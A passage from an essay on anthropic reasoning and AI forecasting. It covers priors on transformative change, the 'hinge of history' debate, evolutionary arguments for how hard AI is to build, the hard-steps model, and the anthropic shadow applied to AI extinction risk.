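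So Alexander's 30% is about right if one accepts both assumptions, but a rate estimated from two events is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which gives probabilities from 4% to 66% for the same amount of growth.

In his rejoinder, *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer disputes the second assumption, arguing that life changed far more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. One of his examples is infant mortality in the United States, which fell from about 15% in the 1910s to 2.6% in 1960 and 0.6% in 2010. The second fall is a sixth of the first in percentage points, but the two are similar in proportion, since the rate was divided by almost six and then by more than four. How much progress has slowed therefore depends partly on the same choice between absolute and proportional measures. If proportional growth over the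 next lifetime were half of what Alexander's figure assumes, the chance of a revolution would drop from 26% to 14%, which is still 200 times the figure for calendar time.

DeBoer also objects that, by Alexander's logic, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason to think their times extraordinary. But people in the 1810s would have been right, because they were living through the industrial revolution. Alexander puts that revolution three or four lifetimes ago. If each lifetime since then had a 30% chance of another, the chance of seeing none so far was between 24% and 34%, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against Alexander's figure.

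Alexander is less sure what to think about the end of humanity. If it came tomorrow, 7% of all people would have been right to expect it in their lifetime, and he tentatively offers 7% as the probability that it will come in ours. But this 7% is a likelihood, the chance of being alive at the end if the end comes now. Turning it into the probability that the end comes now leads back to the doomsday argument, as Alexander suspected.

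### The most influential people ever

William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, gives a more careful version of the argument from rarity. He wants to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors. He therefore measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then. He examines the hypothesis that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

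His prior comes from the self-sampling assumption (SSA). If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are one of the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If a trillion trillion are still to come, the chance is 1 in a million trillion, roughly that of being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

MacAskill then notes that raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of more than 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3, and statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. The case for a decisive century rests on informal arguments about technologies that don't exist yet, and MacAskill doesn't see how these could be millions of times stronger evidence than a good trial.

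He applies this to AI. On a view he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, an AI that improves itself will soon be able to determine the whole future, or will let whoever controls it do so. The people alive just before then would be the most influential ever. He argues that anyone who can't believe we are those people has to reject that view.

A very low probability that we are the most influential people ever is compatible with a high probability of a singularity. Hanson's jump would be the third of its kind, and a fourth might matter more. MacAskill's definition of influence also depends on what people know and can do. If an intelligence explosion began next year and nobody had any idea how to steer it, our time would be momentous but would not count as influential under his definition.

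His second argument depends on this part of the definition. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and knew nothing of the risks that might end humanity, so they would have done better to pass money on to us. Knowledge is still growing, so we should expect later people to be more influential than we are. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the decision depends on the difference between the good one can do by spending and by investing. If both have always risen equally fast, the upward trend is no reason to wait.

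### The average of 1/N

Mogensen objects mainly to the phrase "out of an astronomical number who will ever live". Derek Parfit, the philosopher who introduced the expression "hinge of history", used it to mean a dangerous time that humanity might not survive. But MacAskill's hypothesis can be true only if humanity survives for a very long time. If we knew it was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction, which is the reverse of what Parfit meant.

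One could repair the definition by requiring only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. It is then tempting to divide 1 by that expected number. MacAskill, in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a 2019 post that preceded the paper, did this with centuries. He gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which makes an expected million centuries, and took 1 in a million as the prior for ours. He corrected this a few months later, because SSA requires a different calculation. If history has N centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1/N. When N is uncertain, we have to average these chances:

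P(ours is the most influential century) = sum over all N of P(N) × 1/N

Suppose humanity is 3,000 centuries old and is equally likely to end after ten more centuries or to last 10 million centuries in all. Assume for simplicity that every century has the same number of people.

- The average of 1/N is half of 1/3,010 plus half of 1/10,000,000, which is 1 in 6,018.
- The average N is about 5 million, and 1 divided by that is 1 in 5 million.

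The first figure is more than 800 times the second. The average N depends mostly on long histories, while the average of 1/N depends mostly on short ones, so even a modest chance of early extinction keeps the average of 1/N from becoming tiny. In Mogensen's example, the present generation of 7.7 billion people has a 10% chance of being the last. The probability that we are among the million most influential people from now on is then at least 1 in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's 1 in a million trillion.

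The mistaken formula is correct under the self-indication assumption (SIA). Because SIA gives extra weight to long histories, the chance of being in the most influential century is exactly 1 divided by the average N. But this holds only for someone who doesn't know which century it is. Once we learn that ours is the 3,000th, the chance is far higher than 1 in 5 million under either SIA or SSA, if we still consider every century equally likely to be the most influential. SIA gives 1 in 6,018, and SSA gives about 1 in 3,011 because the doomsday argument makes the short history nearly certain.

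MacAskill's correction keeps his conclusion by narrowing the claim. He now asks how probable it is both that our century is the most influential and that a vast future follows. In the example, this probability is half of 1 in 10 million, or 1 in 20 million. Almost all of the 1 in 6,018 probability comes from the possibility that history ends in a thousand years. Mogensen's point therefore gives much more support to people who fear that a singularity will destroy humanity than to people who expect it to open up the galaxy.

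Yet part of that 1 in 20 million reflects something we already know, which is that our century comes very early if the future is long. In a history of 10 million centuries, only about 1 in 3,300 is as early as ours, whether or not anything important happens now. The remaining dispute is whether early centuries are more likely than late ones to be decisive.

### A prior weighted towards early times

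In the comments on MacAskill's post, Toby Ord argued that a prior over a domain that stretches indefinitely in one direction should decline in that direction instead of staying level up to some arbitrary end. Extinction, or a permanent lock-in of one set of values, can also happen only once. Because an early occurrence rules out a later one, each century is less likely to contain the event than the one before it, even if the risk per century is constant.

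To illustrate, Ord used Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of such an event in the next century at 1 in 2,002 after 2,000 centuries without one. A variant that gives more weight to very high and very low rates puts it at 1 in 4,002. But Ord thinks we should count people instead of centuries. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the chance becomes about 5%, or 2.5% with the variant. He concluded that MacAskill's whole argument depends on a prior that reasonable people can reject. He also found it suspicious that a prior of this kind could nearly rule out extinction in the next century before anyone had looked at the dangers.

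MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule goes wrong for similar claims. Under the rule, the first person ever born would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person of all time, even if billions more were sure to follow. And if exactly three people will ever live, their chances of being the most influential add up to only 3/4, even though one of them must be.

The missing quarter is the probability that the event never happens. The rule therefore suits extinction, lock-in or a singularity, which may never come, but not "most influential person", a title somebody must hold. Ord agreed that he wouldn't use the rule for superlatives in general when the total population is known. The two men were assigning priors to different propositions, and a singularity forecast is closer to Ord's.

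MacAskill also objected that the result depends on whether one starts counting at the industrial revolution, the first humans or the first mammals. Ord answered that the starting point within human history matters little if one counts people, since early populations were so small. But he conceded that Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the event, which "reflects poorly on the prior".

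Counting people also makes this less damaging. If the past amounts to 20 units, each with as many people as are alive now, the chance of 20 failures is 1 in 21. Davidson's remedy of lowering the chance of success in the first trial removes most of the remaining problem. If that chance is 1 in 20, the chance of 20 failures rises to about 49%, while the forecast for the next unit falls only to 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

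Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, uses a prior of the same shape for AI research. The last major breakthrough was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which came nine years ago. He therefore expects to wait about nine years for the next one, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. So even if AGI needs another such breakthrough, this prior doesn't show that AGI is far away.

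### How much evidence it takes

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, believed there was a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he asked how far that was from a reasonable prior. If civilisation lasts for billions of years and every century is equally likely to be the most important, the prior is below 1 in 10 million. But he thought it plausible that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or that there is a 10% chance it will do so within the next 100. Under either assumption, a single century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the launch.

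A remark by MacAskill leads to the same figure. Even 2% annual growth can't continue for 10,000 years, because each atom in the galaxy would then have to support an economy 10^19 times the size of today's. He writes that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in the 10,000 years around us. If that 10% is spread evenly over the 100 centuries, each century has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

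Karnofsky described the remaining gap as a factor of about 100, though it is somewhat larger in odds form. The table shows the likelihood ratio needed to get from each prior to his range. The priors concern slightly different events, so the comparison is rough.

| Prior | Source | Ratio needed for 15% | Ratio needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Karnofsky, all centuries equal | 1.8 million | 4.3 million |
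| 1 in 3,000 | deBoer, calendar time | 530 | 1,290 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Karnofsky, launch within 1,000 centuries | 180 | 430 |
| 1 in 20 | Ord, people born | 3.4 | 8 |

Large likelihood ratios are common in everyday life. Alexander points out that the prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is only about 0.05%, but someone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should abandon that number at once. Suppose that one in ten maternity wards in Los Angeles has such a view, and that one in 10 million elsewhere appears to have one. The likelihood ratio is then a million, and the probability rises to 99.8%. MacAskill gives a more extreme example. The chance of dealing any particular sequence of 52 cards is about 1 in 10^68, yet one look at the table is enough to convince us that we dealt it.

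MacAskill adds that we should react differently if the cards come out in perfect order. A well-shuffled deck is as likely to produce that sequence as any other, but the order could also mean that nobody shuffled the cards. Similarly, he thinks we may believe that we live at the decisive moment because we are reasoning badly.

MacAskill put the chance of seeing apparent signs of a decisive century in a century that isn't decisive at 1%, as if only one of the last hundred centuries had given people strong reasons to think theirs was decisive. He considered this figure generous to the view that ours is decisive, given the birth of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars. At 1%, the signs can be at most 100 times as likely in a decisive century as in one that isn't, however compelling they are. A ratio of 100 raises a prior probability of 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, 1 in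 1,000 to 9%, and 1 in 20 to 84%.

More arguments of the same sort don't raise this limit. Suppose ten arguments each seem to multiply the odds of a coming singularity by ten, which would multiply the odds by 10 billion in total. If there is a 1% chance that a bias shared by everyone working on the question would have made all ten look convincing anyway, together they can multiply the odds by at most 100.

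Karnofsky warns against turning this caution into a fixed rule. Some people presumably will live in the most important century, and we should distrust any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. A low prior would not do this if those people could get evidence whose errors are independent of their hopes and fears. The Hollywood sign and economic statistics are both evidence of this kind. If world output doubled in a year, few people would still rely on a prior based on the share of history that a lifetime covers.

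Until then, a forecaster's starting point matters a great deal. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His evidence is mainly the steady growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. He expects a jump in growth to follow AGI. If we treat AGI and that jump as one event, his move from 30% to 75% requires a likelihood ratio of only 7. Someone who started from deBoer's 0.033% would need a ratio of about 9,000 to reach 75%.

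The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer's later offer to bet Alexander that the economy will remain "normal" through February 2029, as judged by measures such as unemployment, wages and GDP. An abnormal economy would be stronger evidence about who is right than a normal one. Alexander expects AI to take years to spread through the economy even after it can do most office work, so his view might imply only a 5% chance of an abnormal economy by that date. If deBoer's view implies 0.5%, an abnormal economy would favour Alexander's view by 10 to 1, while a normal one would favour deBoer's by 1.05 to 1.

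## What human evolution shows about how hard intelligence is to build

No one has built AGI, but evolution produced general intelligence without foresight, and some people take this as evidence that engineers can build it too. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, noting that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the argument in two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

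Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke this down further:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it is "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that it doesn't take extraordinary luck.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably succeed before too long.

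The third premise depends on how engineers compare with evolution. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman points out that people can plan and use theory, which has let them master fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are hard for evolution. If that advantage carries over to intelligence, then intelligence is no harder for engineers to build than it was for evolution. But confidence in engineers has to come from somewhere other than evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom observe that someone with enough of it wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

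### Rerunning evolution on a computer

A second version of the argument relies on computing power instead of clever engineers. It assumes that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary a population of designs and keep the best ones.

In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take. They counted only animals with nervous systems, since engineers don't need to evolve cells. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. At 100,000 neurons each, they have 10^24 neurons, and other animals might raise the total to 10^25. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to simulate all these neurons a billion times faster than they run in nature. Depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are, Shulman and Bostrom put the requirement at 10^31 to 10^44 operations per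 second. (Their inputs actually give about 10^34 at the low end, because even their simplest model needs about one operation per second for each neuron.)

The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second. Ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so another century at that pace would have added 15 factors of ten and barely reached 10^31, the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's estimate for simulating evolution. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten. They doubted that the argument from evolutionary algorithms could succeed. Their estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because developers trained today's AI systems on data instead of evolving them.

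### One planet in 10^1000

Both versions need the second premise, that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. The fact that it evolved on Earth, the only planet we know well, does not establish this premise, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on just one in 10^1000 planets with life.

Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could have evolved on a planet where no animal had sonar, so finding it here is evidence about how easily it evolves. Suppose sonar exists on either 1% or all of the planets with observers like us, and we consider the two equally likely. Finding sonar on Earth then favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1. Finding intelligence on Earth doesn't favour either of the corresponding hypotheses about intelligence, because every observer would find it on their own planet.

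Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not change the odds that evolving it is easy rather than hard. Every member of that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the likelihood of this observation is 1 on either hypothesis, provided the universe is large enough for at least one success. Only evidence that this selection effect did not guarantee can change the odds.

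Under SIA, the biological evidence barely affects whether we should think intelligence is easy to evolve. If it is easy, there are about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it were extremely hard, so SIA multiplies the odds of easy evolution by that factor. Suppose we start from even odds and biologists then find evidence that favours extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one. The odds against extreme difficulty would still be 10^976 to 1. Anyone who thinks the presumptuous philosopher should have waited for the experiment will object to this reasoning too.

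Shulman and Bostrom note, however, that Earth's age pushes SIA towards an intermediate difficulty, at which evolution usually needs several billion years to produce intelligence but succeeds fairly often. Our civilisation arose when Earth was already 4.5 billion years old. If intelligence usually appeared within a few hundred million years, few observers would find themselves on a planet that old.

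### Octopuses, crows and elephants

For someone who follows SSA, the most useful evidence is convergent evolution, in which lineages develop the same ability independently. Observation selection guarantees that our own ancestors acquired whatever human intelligence requires, but not that any other animal did. The table shows three of Shulman and Bostrom's examples.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Abilities |
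|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | about 300 million years ago | making tools, hiding food from thieves by deception |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | tool use, a sense of number, passing the mirror test |

Humans, octopuses and earthworms all descend from a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Complex learning and tool use evolved several times among its descendants. For example, a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

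Suppose a forecaster has a 50% credence that no stage on the way to human intelligence was extremely hard, and divides the other 50% equally among five places where an extremely hard stage might lie: the origin of life, complex cells, the first nervous systems, the development from those to a brain like a crow's, and the development from there to a human mind. If the fourth were extremely hard, observation selection would explain why our ancestors got through it, but not why octopuses and crows did too. The forecaster can therefore nearly rule out the fourth, which raises the credence that no stage was extremely hard from 50% to about 50/90, or 56%.

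Engineers already have computers, so they don't need to repeat the origin of life or invent complex cells. The relevant chance for AI, that one of the last three stages was extremely hard, falls from 30% to 20/90, or about 22%.

The evidence supports no stronger conclusion, for several reasons. Octopus brains may work in a way that evolution could never have developed into a human mind, just as the methods that let chess programs beat every human player are little use for anything else. Nervous systems evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom, so all these animals may have inherited the same extraordinary luck. Such shared luck may also be hard to detect. For example, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had.

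No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This may not be evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from reaching that level. Humans have occupied the niche and driven many animals to extinction, and every other human species has disappeared. Most civilisations might therefore find themselves alone on their planets even if the last stage of evolving intelligence is easy.

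### Why hard steps all take about as long

The timing of our arrival is also evidence. Brandon Carter, who thought of the doomsday argument, pointed out in 1983 that how long evolution takes to produce observers has no obvious connection with how long a star keeps a planet habitable, so it would be a coincidence if the two were about equal. If evolution typically took much less time, we should have appeared when the Earth was young, and we did not. Carter concluded that it typically takes much longer, so most planets run out of time and ours was lucky.

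He supposed that the luck was concentrated in a few "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the whole habitable period. Hanson used an analogy about picking locks to explain what such steps would look like in the fossil record, and two locks are enough to show the result.

Many burglars each have one hour to open two locks, one after the other, by trying combinations at random. The first lock takes 10 hours on average and the second takes 1,000, so only about one burglar in 20,000 opens both in time. In an hour, a burglar can try so few of either lock's combinations that the chance of opening it barely changes from minute to minute. Among the burglars who succeed, the two opening times are therefore distributed roughly like two points picked at random within the hour. Two such points divide the hour into three parts that average 20 minutes each, so successful burglars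 spend on average about 20 minutes on the first lock and 20 on the second, and have 20 left.

The second lock is a hundred times harder than the first, but successful burglars spend no longer on it. If it took a million hours to open on average, far fewer burglars would succeed, but those who did would still open it in about 20 minutes. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how hard the locks are from how long successful burglars take to open them.

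They do tell us something about how many there are. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the general rule for n hard steps in a habitable period of length T:

average time of step number m = m × T / (n + 1)

If all n hard steps occur within a planet's habitable period T, the time left after the last step is, on average, T/(n + 1). The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another billion, so T is 5.5 billion years. Setting T/(n + 1) equal to the remaining billion years gives n = 4.5, or about five hard steps. Carter had estimated only one or two because he thought the Earth would stay habitable for 10 billion years in all.

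This is a loose estimate. The steps fall at random, so the chance that all n finish as early as ours did is the elapsed fraction of T raised to the power n. With 1.1 billion years left, that chance is about 21% for seven steps, 1% for twenty and one in 3 billion for a hundred. Our arrival date therefore rules out a long series of hard steps. But it is only about twice as probable with five hard steps as with one, so it is weak evidence for five over one.

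Shulman and Bostrom also infer from the model that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the last has only just happened, the chance that another fell within this period is about 0.5%. That one step could still have been arbitrarily improbable, because its difficulty can't be inferred from its timing. Similarly, Brewer and colleagues find, using full indexical conditioning, that life's early start on Earth does not rule out that life is very rare.

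### Were there any hard steps?

Carter dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no reason why it would then have taken so long on Earth. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that earth scientists can easily think of one, since the Earth wasn't fit for humans for most of its history.

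Humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to settle somewhere long-term. The atmosphere did not reach that level reliably until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history so far. Complex cells and animals needed less oxygen, but there was probably too little even for them during about the first half of that history. On this view, each evolutionary step came fairly soon after conditions allowed it, and humans appeared late because the planet took a long time to develop the conditions they needed.

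Mills and colleagues also question whether the usual candidates for hard steps (the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*) were unique. An innovation may look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. Biologists once thought that all plants and algae owed their photosynthesis to a single event, in which a complex cell absorbed a bacterium. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier, nobody could have recognised them as a second case. An innovation may also happen only once because the first lineage to achieve it takes all the available space or changes the environment. Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to the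 hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one of the steps might have waited for the right conditions. But he objects that this does not explain why the steps are spread roughly evenly through the Earth's history, or why the time that life has left is about as long as a typical gap between them. He considers the second fact a remarkable coincidence if there were not several hard steps.

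The even spacing is weaker evidence for the hard-steps model than it looks, because the model predicts equal gaps only as an average over many planets. When four gaps fall at random, the longest averages about eight times the shortest. The longest gap between the five usual candidates is only two or three times the shortest, which is more even than the model would lead us to expect. One likely reason is that people choose candidates partly for their spacing. The eight lists that Mills and colleagues compare range from two to ten steps, and Watson excludes clusters of early transitions because the model doesn't allow for them.

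Watson accepts that the planet caused delays and adds them to the model. Photosynthesis produced oxygen for about half a billion years before it built up in the air, and more than a billion years separate the first complex cells from large animals. *great filter hard step math explained intuitively* compares such a delay to a burning fuse. It takes a fixed time, so one subtracts it from the habitable period before dividing up the rest. Delays totaling 2 billion years reduce the habitable period from 5.5 billion years to 3.5 billion, and a leftover of 1 billion then implies 2.5 hard steps. Watson's own calculation gives two or three.

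Telescope observations may show which view is right. If Mills and colleagues are correct, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson expects astronomers to find only atmospheres like the early Earth's, before it had oxygen. In Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), he said we should know who is right sometime this century.

The answer may matter less for AI than for the search for aliens. AI doesn't depend on oxygen levels, and engineers can skip Watson's best candidates for hard steps, photosynthesis and perhaps complex cells. They need to know whether nervous systems or the human mind took extraordinary luck to evolve, and finding an oxygen-rich planet would not answer that question. Mills and colleagues argue that most components of the human mind exist in other animals, and that Neanderthals may have had comparable minds before our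 ancestors displaced them. But Neanderthals were so closely related to us that they would have benefited from most of the same lucky events.

### Evidence from AI itself

Shulman distinguishes between evidence about how good people are at solving AI problems and evidence about how many hard problems there are. Evolution was valuable as the only example of the second kind. Today's AI systems provide evidence of both kinds, and our existence does not guarantee their success, since we would also have been here to see them fail.

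The forecaster who gave a 22% chance to an extremely hard stage between the first neurons and the human mind might also assume that AI able to lead a quarter of a company's research had a 5% chance of existing by now if there was such a stage, and a 50% chance if there was not. The existence of this AI would then lower the odds of a hard stage from 2:7 to 0.2:7, a probability of just under 3%. Without the evidence from octopuses and crows, the forecaster would have started at 30% and ended at 4%, so that evidence now changes the result by about one percentage point.

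A sceptic would dispute the 5%. If the extremely hard step still lies ahead, AI might have come this far whether or not there is such a step, and the 22% should stay roughly where it was. The evolutionary evidence would then still matter, but more for some abilities than others. Tool use and flexible learning evolved several times, so they are unlikely to be extremely hard steps, even if machines still struggle with them. Fully developed language and mathematics exist only in humans, so there is no similar evolutionary evidence for them, but AI systems already handle both.

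Evolution provides no example of an intelligence far above the human level. Its record can support a forecast of AGI, but Good's intelligence explosion also requires machines to keep improving after they overtake their designers, and the evolutionary record has no bearing on whether they would.

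## What survival so far and a silent sky show about catastrophe

Some researchers argue that humanity's long survival is poor evidence that extinction is improbable, because nobody could have observed the alternative. If they are right, the fact that AI hasn't destroyed us yet shouldn't reassure us either. Nobody has detected a civilisation beyond Earth, and one possible reason is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves at about our stage.

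### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate the first argument with a supervolcano. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an eruption in a given million years, and people survive an eruption one time in ten. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption, and another 50 have an eruption and survivors. So only 50 of the 550 planets that still have people, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who estimated the risk from such records would put it at 9% when it is really 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. With P for the chance of the event and Q for the chance of surviving it, the factor is:

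(1 − P + PQ) / Q

The factor grows as the event becomes deadlier, and it is infinite for an event that nobody survives. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates of such risks that rest on the historical record. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of catastrophes that are too large and too recent for us to have survived. For example, an object 100 km wide can't have hit the Earth in the last million years, or we would not be here. They see a possible sign of the shadow in the Earth's known craters, because nearly all the large ones are very old. But large impacts are so rare that we should expect few recent ones even without the shadow.

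Their paper mentions AI as a possible cause of extinction but concentrates on natural hazards. To apply the argument to AI, suppose a forecaster finds two views equally credible, one that AI carries a 50% risk of extinction per period and the other that it carries a 10% risk. Three periods pass and people are still alive. The chance of surviving that long is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 on the first view and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 on the second. Survival therefore favours the lower-risk view by 5.8 to 1 and raises its credence from 50% to 85%. The forecaster's overall estimate of the risk in the next period falls from 30% to 16%. But if we treat survival as guaranteed for any observer, its likelihood is 1 on both views. The forecaster then learns nothing from the three periods, and the estimate stays at 30%.

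### Survival as ordinary evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow makes no difference to estimates of risk. What we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and it doesn't matter in itself whether we could have had different evidence. He compares two studies, each of ten people who eat a Mediterranean diet and have lived to 100. If the researcher went looking for centenarians, their survival is no evidence that the diet is healthy, but if the researcher picked them at random when they were young, it is very good evidence. Both groups contain only survivors, so the absence of the dead can't be why the first study provides no evidence.

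Thomas accepts that survivors' records contain too few eruptions on average. But survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel. Suppose people survive one eruption in ten, and the record shows one eruption in 11 periods. The table compares a risk of 1/2 per period with a risk of 1/11.

| Evidence | Probability if the risk is 1/2 | Probability if the risk is 1/11 | What it favours |
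|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | lower risk, by 281 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | higher risk, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | lower risk, by 72 to 1 |

Thomas reads Ćirković and colleagues as considering only the effect in the second row. The combined ratio of 72 to 1 is the same as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses, where nobody's survival is at stake. The record is therefore as reliable a guide to the risk as those tosses are to the coin's chance of heads.

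To show that our own existence doesn't change this, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would be there whether or not life on Earth had ended. She estimates the risk of eruptions from the Earth's history in the ordinary way. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same facts about both planets, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Since both exist whichever estimate is right, Thomas sees no reason why this difference should lead them to different estimates. Jill has the same role as the guards outside the rooms in Neal's argument.

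The choice also affects what people should do. Suppose two islands carry yearly risks of death of 50% and 10%, and nobody knows which is which. Each island starts with 1,000 people, each facing the risk independently. After three years, about 125 people are alive on the dangerous island and 729 on the safer one. In the next year, about 135 of these survivors will die if everyone stays, and about 377 if everyone changes islands. Yet if they have learned nothing from surviving, they should be indifferent between the two.

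### The reference class that the shadow needs

In the forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Eli Rose (2024) found the argument of Thomas's paper persuasive. Commenters, drawing on an earlier critique by Toby Crisford, tried to work out which assumptions would make the shadow hold. The shadow needs many inhabited planets, so that somebody is almost certain to survive whatever the risk. It also needs the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with an unusually narrow reference class, containing only people who live at the same stage of their planet's history as we do.

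The table applies this to the risks of 50% and 10%. It assumes very many planets that share the same unknown risk, with equal populations in every period and no fixed end to history.

| Rule | Credence in the 10% risk, in the first period | After surviving three periods |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption (SIA) | 50% | 85% |
| SSA, with everyone who ever lives | 17% | 54% |
| SSA, with only the people in the same period | 50% | 50% |

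In the first two rows, survival counts fully as ordinary evidence and multiplies the odds of the lower risk by 5.8. The odds in the second row start and end lower because the doomsday argument counts against long histories from the beginning. Only the third row has an anthropic shadow. Its reference class is the people in the fourth period, who have all survived three periods, so survival is certain for every member whether the risk is higher or lower. The class also has to change with each period to include different people.

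One commenter, Lukas Finnveden, called this a "wild" reference class and found no sign that Ćirković and colleagues had argued for it or for any other. Another, who posts as trammell, doubted that anyone had. Bostrom's version of SSA for observer-moments would permit it, since it allows the class to change from moment to moment, but that isn't a reason to adopt it.

The anthropic shadow is more plausible for the time before observers existed. If intelligence takes four billion years to evolve, every planet with observers has gone four billion years without a sterilising catastrophe. Under SSA, if there are enough planets, that part of the record is no evidence about natural risks, for the same reason that the evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Thomas would disagree, because we know this particular planet survived.

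AI is different because it can't exist until there are observers to build it. People have been alive throughout AI's history, so the anthropic shadow covers those years only if the reference class excludes everyone who lived a little earlier.

### "AI has not destroyed us yet"

Survival is therefore some evidence that AI is less dangerous than pessimists fear. The evidence is weak because most people who expect AI to kill us expect it of systems more capable than those that exist now, not because of observer selection effects. Suppose the pessimistic view implies that each of the past four years carried a 1% risk of extinction, and the optimistic view implies 0.1%. The chance of surviving all four years is 96.1% on the pessimistic view and 99.6% on the optimistic one. A forecaster who started with a 50% credence in the pessimistic view should now have 49%.

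The volcano model assumes that the risk is the same in every period. If the risk instead depends on what AI systems can do, a safe past is evidence about the next decade only if the hypotheses being compared link past risk to future risk. A pessimist who puts the chance of extinction in the 2030s at 60% can agree with an optimist that the 2020s would probably be safe, so surviving the 2020s would do little to settle their disagreement.

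Survival is stronger evidence against forecasts of an earlier end. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum post, warns against taking reassurance from failed predictions of doom, but a commenter drew a causal diagram of the situation and couldn't see how an anthropic shadow could arise. If someone said there was a 90% chance that we would be dead by now, our survival had a 10% chance on their view and perhaps a 99% chance on a sceptic's. Survival therefore favours the sceptic's view by about 10 to 1, even though nobody would have been alive to observe the opposite result.

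In *Updating in the face of anthropic effects is possible*, Nuño Sempere grants that a record of survival may be hard to learn from, but points out that we can study the causes of a catastrophe instead. His example is a dinosaur astronomer who has seen only small meteorites, because a big one would kill every dinosaur. The astronomer can still find out where meteorites come from. It would be reassuring to learn that they come from a debris cloud made only of small rocks, or that a giant laser could intercept large ones.

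For existential risks in general, Sempere suggests looking at the competence of institutions, the strength of preventive measures and how plausible each step towards catastrophe is. This is good advice whether or not the anthropic shadow exists. Early steps towards an AI catastrophe can happen many times without killing anyone, so we can observe a long series of them, which we can't do with extinction. They have the same role as the non-fatal eruptions in the volcano model.

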